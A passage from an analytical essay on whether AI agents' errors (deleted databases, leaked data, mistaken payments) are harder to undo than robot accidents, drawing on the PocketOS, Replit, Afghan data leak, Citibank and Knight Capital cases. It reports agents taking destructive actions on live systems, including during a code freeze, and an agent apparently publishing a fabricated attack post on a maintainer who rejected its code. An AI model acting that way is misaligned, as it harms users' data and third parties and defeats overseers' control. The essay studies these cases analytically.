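The cause of a smaller loss in July 2026 is clearer, though the account rests on a single Reddit post by the developer involved. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes how the developer connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command does this using a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live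 database. The command then emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of instructions.

The reset affected all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about software tools as well as users, reviews and likes. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated instructions did not include them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill parts of it by hand. Someone checking commands for the word "delete" would not have noticed this one.

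### Does recovery answer the argument?

Defenders of the view that a software agent's errors are easier to undo than a robot's can fairly cite PocketOS, probably the most widely read case of 2026. An agent deleted its production database along with the apparent backups, but the whole database was later restored. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude of the University of Chicago. He recovered the files through Dropbox, a service that keeps copies of its users' files online. On this view, even the alarming stories about agents support the usual contrast, because the lost data could be recovered and a crushed hand can't be restored from a copy.

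The recovery did not undo all the harm from the PocketOS deletion, because the rental companies had already spent their Saturday without records and the drivers had already waited at the counter. But people also lose a morning when a robot jams a conveyor belt, so this lasting harm does not show that the deletion was harder to undo than a comparable accident with a robot.

Restoring deleted data can also erase work done since the deletion. From Friday or Saturday until Sunday, the rental companies were using a database restored from a three-month-old backup and adding reconstructed bookings to it. The database that Railway recovered would have stopped at Friday afternoon, so putting it back unchanged would have removed the weekend's entries, much as deleting a table removed somebody else's row in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Keeping both sets of records would mean merging them and deciding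 which was right where they disagreed. Railway's account does not describe how PocketOS did this. Crane had written on Saturday that some newer customers were in the payment system but missing from his restored database, and that this mismatch would take weeks to clean up. Recovering the original accounts presumably made that job easier.

The recovery also depended on a copy that Crane did not know about, or on backups that he believed were gone. Railway kept its disaster backups in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center, but they also allowed recovery from a mistaken command. PocketOS could not have counted on them. On its own, the company could have restored its data only to its state three months before the deletion.

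Companies that store data for other people, however, have their own reasons to keep spare copies, whereas nobody keeps copies of the crockery in a kitchen. Digital losses may therefore be reversible more often than their victims think, and reports written in the first days will tend to make them look more permanent than they are. For example, anyone classifying the PocketOS case from Crane's first post would have recorded three months of lost data.

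The same caution applies to the Replit case. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a service for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs 487 incidents, describes this as real data loss. Replit's chief executive acknowledged that an agent had "deleted data from the production database", in a post that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites. But the registry uses its description to distinguish the case from a security demonstration with no documented harm to customers, and the description would also fit data that was restored the next day.

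Famous cases are a poor guide to the rest, because a company is likely to get unusual help when millions of people are reading about its problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers many incidents that drew less attention. Among the reports that made clear whether the data could be recovered, 40 percent described losses that were at least partly permanent. Everything was lost in 23 percent, as with personal files that had no backup, and some data was lost in 17 percent, as with work that a programmer had not yet saved to version control.

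Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, studied recovery features in 50 systems for running AI agents and found 128 public reports of people using them. Only 19 reports describe a full recovery, 54 describe a partial one, 45 describe a failure, and ten describe none of these outcomes. Rollback, the feature that the usual contrast between software and robots relies on most, worked fully in one of 15 reports. Many of these people may have been trying to resume a crashed run rather than retrieve deleted data, so the failures are not necessarily all permanent losses.

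Neither set of reports gives a rate for agent errors in general. Public reports probably overrepresent failed recoveries, because people who get their files back at the first attempt rarely write about it. Even so, the reports make it hard to argue that agent deletions nearly always end like the one at PocketOS. Many of the permanent losses involved files on someone's own computer, with no hosting company keeping a spare copy, and a backup made that morning would have prevented most of the damage.

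## Sent messages and leaked data

A backup can't undo sending a message to the wrong person, because the sender still has the original and somebody else now controls a copy.

### Why nobody can recall a delivered email

An email between two organizations passes through at least two servers. The sender's mail program sends the message to the first, which belongs to the sender's organization or to a company it pays. That server looks up which machine accepts mail for the recipient's address and transmits the message to it. The receiving server replies with a code confirming that it has accepted the message and will deliver it. The rules mail servers follow include no command for taking back an accepted message, and the sender has no authority over the server that now holds it.

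The "undo send" button in many mail programs works by delay: the program waits a few seconds after the user presses "send", and the button cancels the message before it leaves. This helps a person who spots the wrong name in that time. A software agent normally goes straight on to its next tool call, so the delay helps only if a person or another program checks the message in the meantime.

Some office mail systems also have a recall command, which can work inside one organization because the same administrators control both mailboxes. If the recipient works elsewhere, the command only sends a second message requesting deletion of the first. The other organization's server can ignore this request or show it to the recipient, who may then open the first message out of curiosity. An administrator can therefore retrieve the misdirected salary review only if Maria shares a mail system with the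 sender and hasn't read the email yet.

### Copies and readers

Sending a message can permanently leave a copy outside the sender's control, and it can permanently change what its readers know, believe or do. Either effect can occur without the other. An email may sit unopened on a stranger's server, while a recipient who reads a salary in a review sent by mistake will still know it after deleting the review.

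A correction may change readers' minds about a false message if it reaches them, but there is nothing to correct if the message was true. Readers may also have acted on the message already. If an agent emailed one supplier's price to a rival and the rival lowered its own bid, deleting the email from every mailbox would leave the lower bid in place.

### An extra copy cures a deletion but not a disclosure

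People can restore deleted data from a single good copy they can reach, but to contain a leak they must eliminate every copy held by anyone who was not meant to have the data.

Suppose that five copies of a file exist and that each has an even chance of surviving the month, independently of the others. There is about a 97 percent chance that at least one copy survives, which would allow a deleted original to be recovered, but only about a 3 percent chance that none survives, which is what containing a leak would require. If there are n copies and each survives with probability p, the chance of recovering from a deletion is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and the chance of containing a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ, so every additional copy raises the first and lowers the second. Real copies don't survive independently, and the formula ignores what readers remember, so the true chance of containing a leak may be lower still.

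Good backup practice makes a disclosure harder to contain. The recipient's organization probably copies its mail every night to devices in several places, so someone who receives a file by mistake and deletes it may still leave several copies in those backups.

Waghmare and Sufi build this difference into the rules for their reversibility scale. A company may place an action in a more reversible class if it first saves a copy of the earlier state and specifies how to restore it and how long the copy will last. They don't allow this for disclosures, because the saved copy has no effect on what outsiders know.

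Waghmare and Sufi treat notifications less strictly. If an agent changes a record and the system notifies people as a side effect, the class depends only on whether somebody can reverse the change to the record. But if an agent adds "redundancy meeting with Tom" to a shared calendar, the whole department may learn about Tom's redundancy within seconds, even though anyone can delete the entry. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts such notifications may choose a higher class.

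A disclosure is also harder to notice than a deletion. People discover a deletion when they look for the data and find it gone, as the car-rental companies did the morning after the PocketOS deletion. A disclosure leaves the sender's data unchanged, so nobody at the sender's end has reason to investigate.

### Secrets that people can replace

Some disclosures matter much less once the owner finds out. If a password leaks, the owner can choose a new one, which makes the old one useless. Banks replace card numbers for the same reason, and a company can cancel a leaked access token like the one in the PocketOS case. The old secret stays public, but the owner regains control of whatever it protected, which is usually all that mattered. If the owner replaces or cancels the secret before anyone has used it, the result is close to exact restoration.

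Replacing a leaked password or encryption key does not undo what somebody has already done with it. An intruder who used the password to copy a mailbox still has the mail. A new encryption key protects new files, but anyone with the leaked key and copies of the old files can still open them.

People cannot change their medical history after it leaks, or the fact that they once informed on a criminal gang. They cannot change their fingerprints either, which is a problem because phones and doors accept fingerprints in place of passwords.

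In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that thieves had stolen its records of background investigations. OPM (2015) first estimated that the records included the fingerprints of about 1.1 million people, then raised the number to about 5.6 million after finding archived records that it had not analyzed. The thieves also obtained Social Security numbers and other sensitive information for 21.5 million people, including those whose fingerprints were stolen. The agency offered everyone affected, and their dependent children, free protection against identity theft and fraud. This protection may help if a criminal opens a bank account in a victim's name, but it doesn't make the fingerprints secret again.

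Federal experts believed that thieves could do little with the fingerprints at the time, though OPM warned that this could change "as technology evolves". The danger also depends on whose fingerprints they are. *OPM*, a Christian Science Monitor article on the theft, reported that American officials feared the stolen data could help China identify US spies abroad. A spy who crosses a border under a new name still has the same fingerprints. Because the theft was a deliberate attack, it is evidence of how long a disclosure can last, not of how often software agents or robots cause one.

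### The Afghan spreadsheet

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, many Afghans who had worked with British forces applied to move to Britain. On 22 February 2022 a British defense official emailed a spreadsheet of applicants to a trusted contact outside the Ministry of Defence. According to *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, the official had a legitimate reason to share some of the data and believed the file contained only that data. Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* reports that the sender expected to share the details of around 150 applicants. The file also had hidden rows, which brought it to 33,345 lines, with the names and contact details of about 18,700 applicants and, in some cases, information about their relatives.

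The ministry learned of the leak almost 18 months later, on 14 August 2023, after somebody posted the details of ten of these people on Facebook. It asked Facebook to take the posts down, but that could not remove the file from the computers of people who already had it. The ministry also went to court, and on 1 September the High Court granted a super-injunction, which barred the press from reporting the leak or the existence of the order. The court accepted the ministry's view that publicity would make the Taliban highly likely to obtain the list.

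David Williams, a journalist at the *Daily Mail*, had already agreed to hold the story back to protect the people on the list. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he recalled warning officials that the story would be hard to contain because foreign nationals in other countries already knew about the leak. A British court can stop British newspapers from publishing a story, but it has little power over someone abroad who has the file.

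Secrecy also made it harder to warn the people on the list. Warning thousands of people reveals to others that there is a list to look for, whereas someone who has lost data can ask anybody for help without making the loss worse. The ministry tried to contact applicants in Pakistan within days, but most of the people affected heard nothing until the court lifted the order on 15 July 2025. Sara de Jong, a professor at the University of York who works with Afghan interpreters, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the official safety advice issued then came far too late. For example, people were advised to hide their social media profiles, but they had needed to do this 22 months earlier.

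Since the government could not get the list back, it moved some of the people on it to Britain. In April 2024 it opened a secret relocation scheme for people whom the leak had put at the highest risk and who did not qualify under another scheme. By July 2025 the ministry expected the scheme to bring 7,355 people to Britain, including relatives, at a cost of around £850 million, of which about £400 million had already been spent. The estimate did not include compensation claims or legal costs, which had reached at least £2.5 million.

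The National Audit Office did not receive enough evidence to be confident in the £850 million figure. The ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately, which it attributed to the super-injunction. The ministry later cut the expected number of people to 4,926, mainly because it found that others qualified for the existing scheme for Afghans who had worked with the British government. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) includes this revision and gives a figure of £5.7 billion for all the Afghan schemes since 2021, but most of the people in those schemes did not need the leak to qualify.

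Relocation is a very large-scale form of compensation. It can put a family out of reach of anyone who might use the list, but the family has to leave its country, and the list remains wherever it has spread.

### The same mistakes with an agent

The case shows that sending a lot of data takes little more effort than sending a little. The official would have pressed the same button to send 150 applicants' details as to send 18,700. An agent's email tool works the same way, because the model supplies a file's name and the tool attaches the whole file, however long it is. A person sent the spreadsheet, though, so the case isn't evidence of how often software agents leak data.

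An agent might well have avoided this mistake, since a program that reads a spreadsheet normally reads the hidden rows too. But it could make a similar one by checking only the first page of a long document and then attaching all of it.

The ministry had made a different mistake in September 2021, when its staff put applicants' addresses in the "to" field of an email instead of the "bcc" field, which hides recipients from one another. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined the ministry £350,000 for that breach and two similar ones. The ministry also said it would pay each of 277 people up to £4,000. Between 2021 and 2025, the unit that handled the Afghan applications had 49 data breaches, seven of them serious enough for the ministry to report to the commissioner.

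All of these people were working under great pressure, so their record is weak evidence about office staff in general. The Defence Committee concluded in July 2026 that the spreadsheet leak was "not simply an individual mistake but a foreseeable systemic failure", as Markson (2026) reports in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*. The committee blamed unsuitable tools, weak procedures and insufficient training, among other causes. Replacing the official with an agent would not by itself fix the tools or procedures. An agent must also choose the recipients, the field for their addresses and the attachment, and a mail server will accept the message even if one of those choices is wrong.

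Agents have also exposed data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes about 35 leaks of secrets among its incidents and exploits. Some of the exploits may have been demonstrations in which no outsider received anything, so the figure isn't a count of confirmed disclosures.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent apparently published a damaging accusation against a real person, Shambaugh, who describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that has about 130 million downloads a month. An account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. The change was a minor speed improvement, in response to a task labeled as a good first one for new contributors (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires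 a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution.

The account replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The post called him prejudiced and insecure, and claimed he feared for his own value if software could do his work. According to Shambaugh, it drew on his past contributions and personal information from the web, and presented invented details as fact. The account later posted an apology.

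Shambaugh thinks it more than likely that no human told the agent to write the post, but he inferred this without knowing who was running the agent. The agent seems to have run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers and often leave to work unattended. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and warns that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, contained a good deal of human activity passed off as AI behavior. If a person dictated the post, that person made the attack, and it is not an example of an agent's error.

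The apology, whoever wrote it, did not take the accusations out of circulation. Shambaugh's account quotes long passages of the original post, so they would remain online even if the owner deleted it. One of his readers advised him to link to archived copies in case that happened. He had good reason to keep the passages, because a victim who wants to answer an attack needs evidence of what it said. A second post under the agent's name included the line "Blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior", which was directed at Shambaugh.

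An article about the affair on Ars Technica, a technology news site, contained quotes fabricated by AI. The site withdrew the article, which stopped new readers from finding the quotes there, but people who had already read it could go on believing them.

Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual", though he worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and count it against him. He could at least answer it in public, and people who search for his name may find his answer beside the accusations. A colleague whose salary has leaked can't rebut it, because the figure is correct. If the agent did act alone, the case supports the claim that a software agent's errors can be harder to undo than a robot's, but it doesn't show that such errors are usually serious.

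### When nobody uses the leak

Skeptics can object that a leaked file may never be read and so may harm no one, whereas a robot that breaks a worker's arm has certainly caused an injury.

The Afghan case partly supports this objection. In June 2025 an independent review by Paul Rimmer found it unlikely that the Taliban would target people just because they were on the list. Rimmer also thought the file might not have spread as widely as the government first feared, and that its value to the Taliban had fallen. According to the National Audit Office, he described the relocation scheme as an extremely significant response to a "potentially limited" additional risk. The government closed the scheme after his review.

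Witnesses before the House of Commons Defence Committee disputed Rimmer's reasoning. He had emphasized that the Taliban would already have had much of the data from the previous Afghan government. De Jong replied that this government never held such records for the interpreters, drivers and mechanics who worked for the British army. She also pointed out that Rimmer had not ruled out an additional threat to the people on the list.

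De Jong and her colleagues surveyed Afghans affected by the leak, including 231 whom the ministry had notified. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* reports that 49 of these said family members or colleagues had died because of the leak. The respondents attributed the deaths to the leak themselves, and the Taliban had been hunting people who worked with Western forces long before it. Williams and Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter, both told the committee they could not prove that the leak had caused any particular attack. But the lack of proof is weak evidence that the leak did no harm, because someone on the list whose house the Taliban search may never find out whether the list led them there, whereas a worker whose arm is broken by a robot usually knows the cause.

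A leak can also do harm before anyone misuses the data. Of the same 231 people, 207 reported serious effects on their mental health, such as panic attacks and sleepless nights. Those worst affected may have been the most likely to answer the survey, and the ministry's late and alarming notices probably added to the distress. Even so, a person who learns that an enemy may have their address has to take precautions or live with the risk, and either can be hard on them.

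The objection also compares an actual injury with a danger that has not yet caused harm. An unread leak is more like a robot arm that swings through a space where nobody is standing. But the danger from the arm ends when it stops, while the danger from a leaked file lasts as long as someone holds the file and the information is useful. That may be a few years for a phone number, but it is the owner's lifetime for fingerprints, and better technology may increase the danger over that time.

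A small risk to each person can also add up. If the leak raised each of the 18,700 applicants' chance of a serious attack by one in a thousand, we should expect about 19 more victims, though almost all the applicants would not be attacked. This supports the worst-case claim but not the typical-case one.

The objection is much stronger in the typical case, where an email goes to the wrong person, who ignores it or deletes it unread. If no other copy survives, nothing that matters has changed, and the error is more like putting a cup on the wrong shelf than breaking an arm. But the sender usually has only the recipient's word that the email was ignored or deleted.

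## Executed payments

Money sent by mistake can be returned in full, unlike a secret that someone has read. Whether the payer can make the recipient return the money depends on how far the payment has gone, which system carried it and who received it.

### From authorization to finality

Suppose an agent books a hotel room for $300 with its user's card. The hotel's bank asks the bank that issued the card to approve the charge, and the issuer checks the card and reserves the money. This step, called authorization, takes a second or two. Clearing comes later, when the two banks exchange the details of the payment and work out what one owes the other. They usually do this for many payments at once. If one bank owes the other $900,000 for its customers' payments and is owed $700,000 in return, only $200,000 has to move. Settlement is the transfer of that sum between the banks, often through their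 accounts at a central bank.

Payment finality is the point after which neither the payer nor the payer's bank can revoke a payment. It doesn't have to coincide with settlement. In a chargeback, a card network can order the hotel's bank to send back the $300 weeks after the banks have settled. An instant payment goes through every stage within seconds and is final almost as soon as the user has approved it.

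Finality exists to protect payees. A shop that has handed over a television needs to know that the buyer's bank won't take the money back next week. If a chargeback succeeds, the shop may lose both the television and the payment. Making payments easier for payers to undo therefore makes them riskier for payees.

Once a payment is final, the payer can't revoke it, but that doesn't settle who is entitled to the money. The payer can still ask for it back and, if the payee refuses, go to court.

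A public blockchain is a record of payments that many computers keep jointly. No single organization controls it, and payments don't go through banks. The sender authorizes a payment by signing it with a secret key, and the computers add it to the record. Once they have added enough later entries, changing the payment is impractical, and only someone with the recipient's key can send the money back. Bitcoin has no issuer, but some digital tokens have one who can freeze or destroy them, so the sender of those tokens may have someone to appeal to.

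The table below gives the main differences in outline. Exact deadlines depend on the network, the country and the reason for the dispute.

| System | What a payer can reverse | For how long | If the payer's own agent made the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and debit cards | Charges that the payer did not authorize, and goods that never came or were not as described | Weeks to months | Weak grounds if the seller delivered what the agent ordered |
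| US bank debits, which the payee collects from the payer's account | Debits that the payer did not authorize | Weeks for a consumer, days for a business | Weak grounds if the payer gave the agent access to the account |
| Instant payments (FedNow in the US, SEPA Instant for euros) | Nothing, though the payer's bank can ask for the money back | No period for reversal after the payment goes through | The payee normally has to agree |
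| Public blockchains | Nothing | No period for reversal after the network confirms the payment | The recipient has to send the money back |

A bank may have to refund a customer for a fraudulent instant payment out of its own funds, but the refund doesn't reverse the payment. Rights to reverse a payment exist mainly to deal with fraud and dishonest sellers, so they offer much less to someone whose own agent picked the wrong payee or typed an extra zero.

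### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money. This matched the loan's outstanding principal, which was not due for another three years.

According to *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court, the error began with awkward software. The easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. Staff had to check three boxes and enter the internal account's number for each. The employee who entered the payment did this for only one box, and the two people who had to approve it also believed that one was enough. A warning appeared that funds would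 leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. The second of the three employees clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave.

People made this mistake, but a software agent filling in the same form could make it too.

Citibank's staff noticed the error the next morning, when they compared the previous day's incoming and outgoing payments, and began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m. Managers acting for about two hundred lenders returned some $385 million. Ten others, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. Revlon was in trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value, which gave these managers a strong financial reason to refuse. Returning the $500 million would have left their clients with claims worth perhaps $100 million to $150 million.

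Citibank began suing the managers six days after the payment. The district court quickly barred them from moving the disputed money and, with their consent, kept the freeze in place until the trial that December. New York law generally requires people to return money paid to them by mistake. An exception lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt under certain conditions, including that the creditor did not know about the mistake. On 16 February 2021 (Choate, 2022), the district court applied this exception and ruled that the lenders could keep the money.

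The appeals court vacated that judgment on 8 September 2022, almost 25 months after the payment. It held that the exception did not protect the managers, because they had notice of the mistake and because the loan was not yet due. The court sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings, so the ruling did not itself return the money.

Citibank had most of the advantages a payer could hope for. It knew who had the money, the recipients were professional investors whom it could sue in New York, and a court order kept the disputed funds in place. A company with less money might not have been able to pay the lawyers or do without the $500 million for so long. Once a payment is final, a payer's best hope may well be an honest recipient, since Citibank recovered 43 percent of the principal by asking for it.

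### Knight Capital's 45 minutes of trading

Citibank had a list of the people it had paid, but a program that trades on a stock market deals with whoever is there, often for a fraction of a second. Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges.

The program's servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, a counter had stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold as much as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

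In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. On 1 August, customers' orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. It kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders.

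Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which let incoming orders start Power Peg on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is usually a sensible response to a faulty software update, but here the earlier version contained the fault. The rollback also did not reverse the trades Knight had already made.

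Each of those trades had somebody on the other side. Exchanges can cancel plainly mistaken trades, which they identify mainly by how far the price was from the market. A mistaken order at an ordinary price looks like any other order, and the person who accepts it may have resold the shares before anyone suspects an error. Canceling the first trade would then leave that person owing shares to a third party. This is probably why so many of Knight's trades stood. Knight could close the remaining positions only by trading again at whatever price the market then offered.

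People who never traded with Knight also lost money. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved more than 10 percent. The SEC noted that some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Repaying those who got worse prices would mean working out what each share would have cost if Knight's program had worked properly.

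Knight's program didn't involve a language model and made no judgments about whom to pay, but the case is still good evidence that one software error can lead to millions of final transactions before people find its cause. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because most of the known loss was money and fell on the company that made the mistake.

### Errors on ledgers that somebody can correct

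A much larger error on paper was far easier to correct. On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, was paying out promotional prizes that should have totalled 620,000 won, about $420, but chose bitcoin as the unit instead of won. Customers' accounts then showed 620,000 bitcoins they should not have had, worth more than $40 billion.

Bithumb held far fewer bitcoins than that. *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti* ("620,000 bitcoins instead of money"), a report on the Turkish news site Haberler, explains that the balances existed only in the exchange's internal records and that no bitcoin had moved on the blockchain. Bithumb noticed the error after 20 minutes and finished restricting the accounts of 695 customers 15 minutes later. It recovered 618,212 bitcoins, or 99.7 percent, through account corrections and voluntary returns.

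The other 1,788 bitcoins were harder to recover, because customers had sold them or moved them out of their accounts before the restrictions took effect. The sales briefly pushed the price of bitcoin on Bithumb about 17 percent below the price elsewhere. Bithumb had recovered 93 percent of the 1,788 within three days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026), and 99 percent by 10 March. It had to go to court for the last seven. The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026) reports that some recipients insisted they had no duty to return anything.

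The law favored Bithumb because it had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won, so winners could not easily claim to have expected a fortune. Criminal charges were less certain. In 2021 South Korea's Supreme Court had acquitted a man who kept bitcoin sent to him by mistake, ruling that cryptocurrency was not "property" under the criminal law. Bithumb therefore sued four users for unjust enrichment, the rule that people must return gains they have no legal right to keep. Bithumb had won three of the cases by 28 October, according to Hong (2026), *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* ("Bithumb wins its third suit in a row over the mistaken bitcoin payout"). The largest, for about 500 million won, was still waiting for a hearing in late November.

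Bithumb stopped almost the entire error from spreading in little more than half an hour, but nearly nine months later it was still suing over a tiny remainder, which was harder to undo because somebody had acted on the false balance. Lee (2026) reports in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* that the exchange also reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won after the error, so correcting its records did not fix everything.

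The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reports criticism that Bithumb had no second person to approve such payments. At Citibank, two people approved the payment after a third entered it, so another approver might not have helped if everyone had misread the form in the same way.

### An agent's mistaken transfer

Two weeks after Bithumb's error, an AI agent reportedly gave away all its holdings of a token. The developer Nick Pash had set up the agent, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, on 20 February. He gave it an account on X and a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000, and told it to turn the money into $1 million, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Strangers then created a token with the bot's name. On 22 February the bot posted that it had tried to give a beggar four dollars and had "accidentally sent him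 my entire holdings", worth a quarter of a million dollars.

Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the bot sent about 52 million tokens, a thousand times as many as intended. That doesn't quite fit the four-dollar figure, since a thousandth of $250,000 is $250. Sikder attributes the transfer to a software bug but relies on two other news outlets for the facts. The bot's own post isn't a record of the cause, and neither was the PocketOS agent's confession. An account with a token named after it also benefits from attention, which is a reason to be cautious about calling the transfer an accident. The $250,000 value is uncertain too, because selling 52 million units of a minor token at once would probably push the price down.

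If the transfer was a mistake, it meets the definition of an irreversible error. Bithumb could correct customers' balances because it kept the ledger. Pash did not control the blockchain or the recipient's wallet, so he could only ask for the tokens back. The recipient was known by a nickname on X, which would have made him harder to sue than Revlon's lenders.

### Who pays when an agent pays wrongly

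A payer who can't reverse a payment may still recover the loss from someone else, such as the seller, a bank or the company that provides the agent. The new schemes for agents' payments only partly settle who must cover the loss.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives the example of an agent with $5,000 to plan a family vacation. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized the agent to spend the money, and the airline and hotel supplied exactly what it ordered, so the usual grounds for a dispute do not apply. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded an AI company, argues that no rule determines who should bear such a loss.

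Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, explains that if consumers give an agent their bank credentials, US law presumes that they authorized its transfers, even ones they didn't intend. They can end this presumption by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but only for later payments. For wire transfers and business payments, the customer is generally bound by the payment if the bank and customer agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

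Credit cards give the consumer somewhat more protection, because a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. In practice, the merchant rather than the bank then bears the loss. If the merchant shipped exactly what an agent ordered, the dispute moves the loss from one blameless party to another.

The schemes concentrate on proving what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed records, called mandates, of what a user asked for and approved. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, check the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase and leaves existing card dispute rights in place. A user who reads the approval request would catch a payment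 to the wrong shop, but Wagman expects companies to drop the requirement, since an agent that has to ask each time does little more than speed up checkout.

Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that such records matter because many disputes will depend on what each side can prove. But a signed mandate for "a beach hotel under $1,500" can't show whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach was close enough. Even if Visa's rules were followed, a user can still sue the agent's provider, claiming that the agent exceeded its authority, and the law on such claims is unsettled. Greenwood's *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* finds arguments for holding the consumer, the agent's side or the merchant responsible, but no definitive ruling. In a debate reported in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement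 attorney took the consumer's side, saying that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

Wagman would assign the loss in advance to whichever party could prevent it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that had not adopted chip cards pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. If AI providers had to refund users for their agents' errors, users would be much less likely to care that a payment on a public blockchain is still hard to reverse.

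### Can money make the loss good?

Even in the worst of these cases, the loss was mainly financial, so repayment could make up for most of it. A payer who gets back the full sum with interest is in nearly the same position as before, but compensation does not restore a worker's crushed hand. A mistaken payment by itself also transfers money without destroying it. Revlon's lenders had the money that Citibank lost, whereas nobody gains the use of the worker's hand.

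This objection is right about most payments, and it is a strong reason not to use the size of a financial loss to show that software errors are harder to undo than injuries. But it assumes that somebody can and will pay in time. If a payee is anonymous and keeps the money, there may be nobody to sue. If the payee is insolvent, the payer may have to claim alongside other creditors. If each creditor receives 20 cents on the dollar, the payer recovers $10,000 of a mistaken $50,000 payment. Citibank came close to having this problem. If the lenders had kept the money, the bank might have tried to recover it from Revlon, whose debt it had in effect paid, but Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, while the appeal was still undecided.

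The payer can also go out of business before the money comes back. Suppose a bakery has $60,000 in its account and its agent pays a $50,000 bill to the wrong company. The bakery has $10,000 left and owes its staff $30,000 on Friday. A bank might lend it the missing $20,000, but if not, the staff may leave and the bakery may close. A court can later order the recipient to return the $50,000 with interest, which may be enough to pay the bakery's creditors but will not reopen the shop or bring back its customers. Even Knight, a far larger business, had trouble meeting the capital requirements for brokers after its error.

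These losses depend on how much money the payer has in reserve and how long repayment takes. An emergency loan or a prompt insurance payout can prevent many of them even when nobody can reverse the payment. Neither can prevent the pain of a broken arm or guarantee that the arm heals fully.

The comparison changes if the robot has damaged property rather than injured somebody. Money can cover a dented cabinet as well as a mistaken transfer, and the cabinet's owner has the advantage of usually knowing whose robot hit it. An agent's mistaken $200 payment may be easier to put right than the dent if it went to an honest shop, but will probably be harder if it went to a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

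## How often agent actions cannot be undone, and what design can change

Individual deletions, leaks and payments show that some errors by software agents are permanent, but they don't show how often agents do things that nobody can undo. Two sets of figures from 2026 suggest different rates, one below 1 percent and the other above 20 percent, mainly because they count different things.

### Eight calls in a thousand

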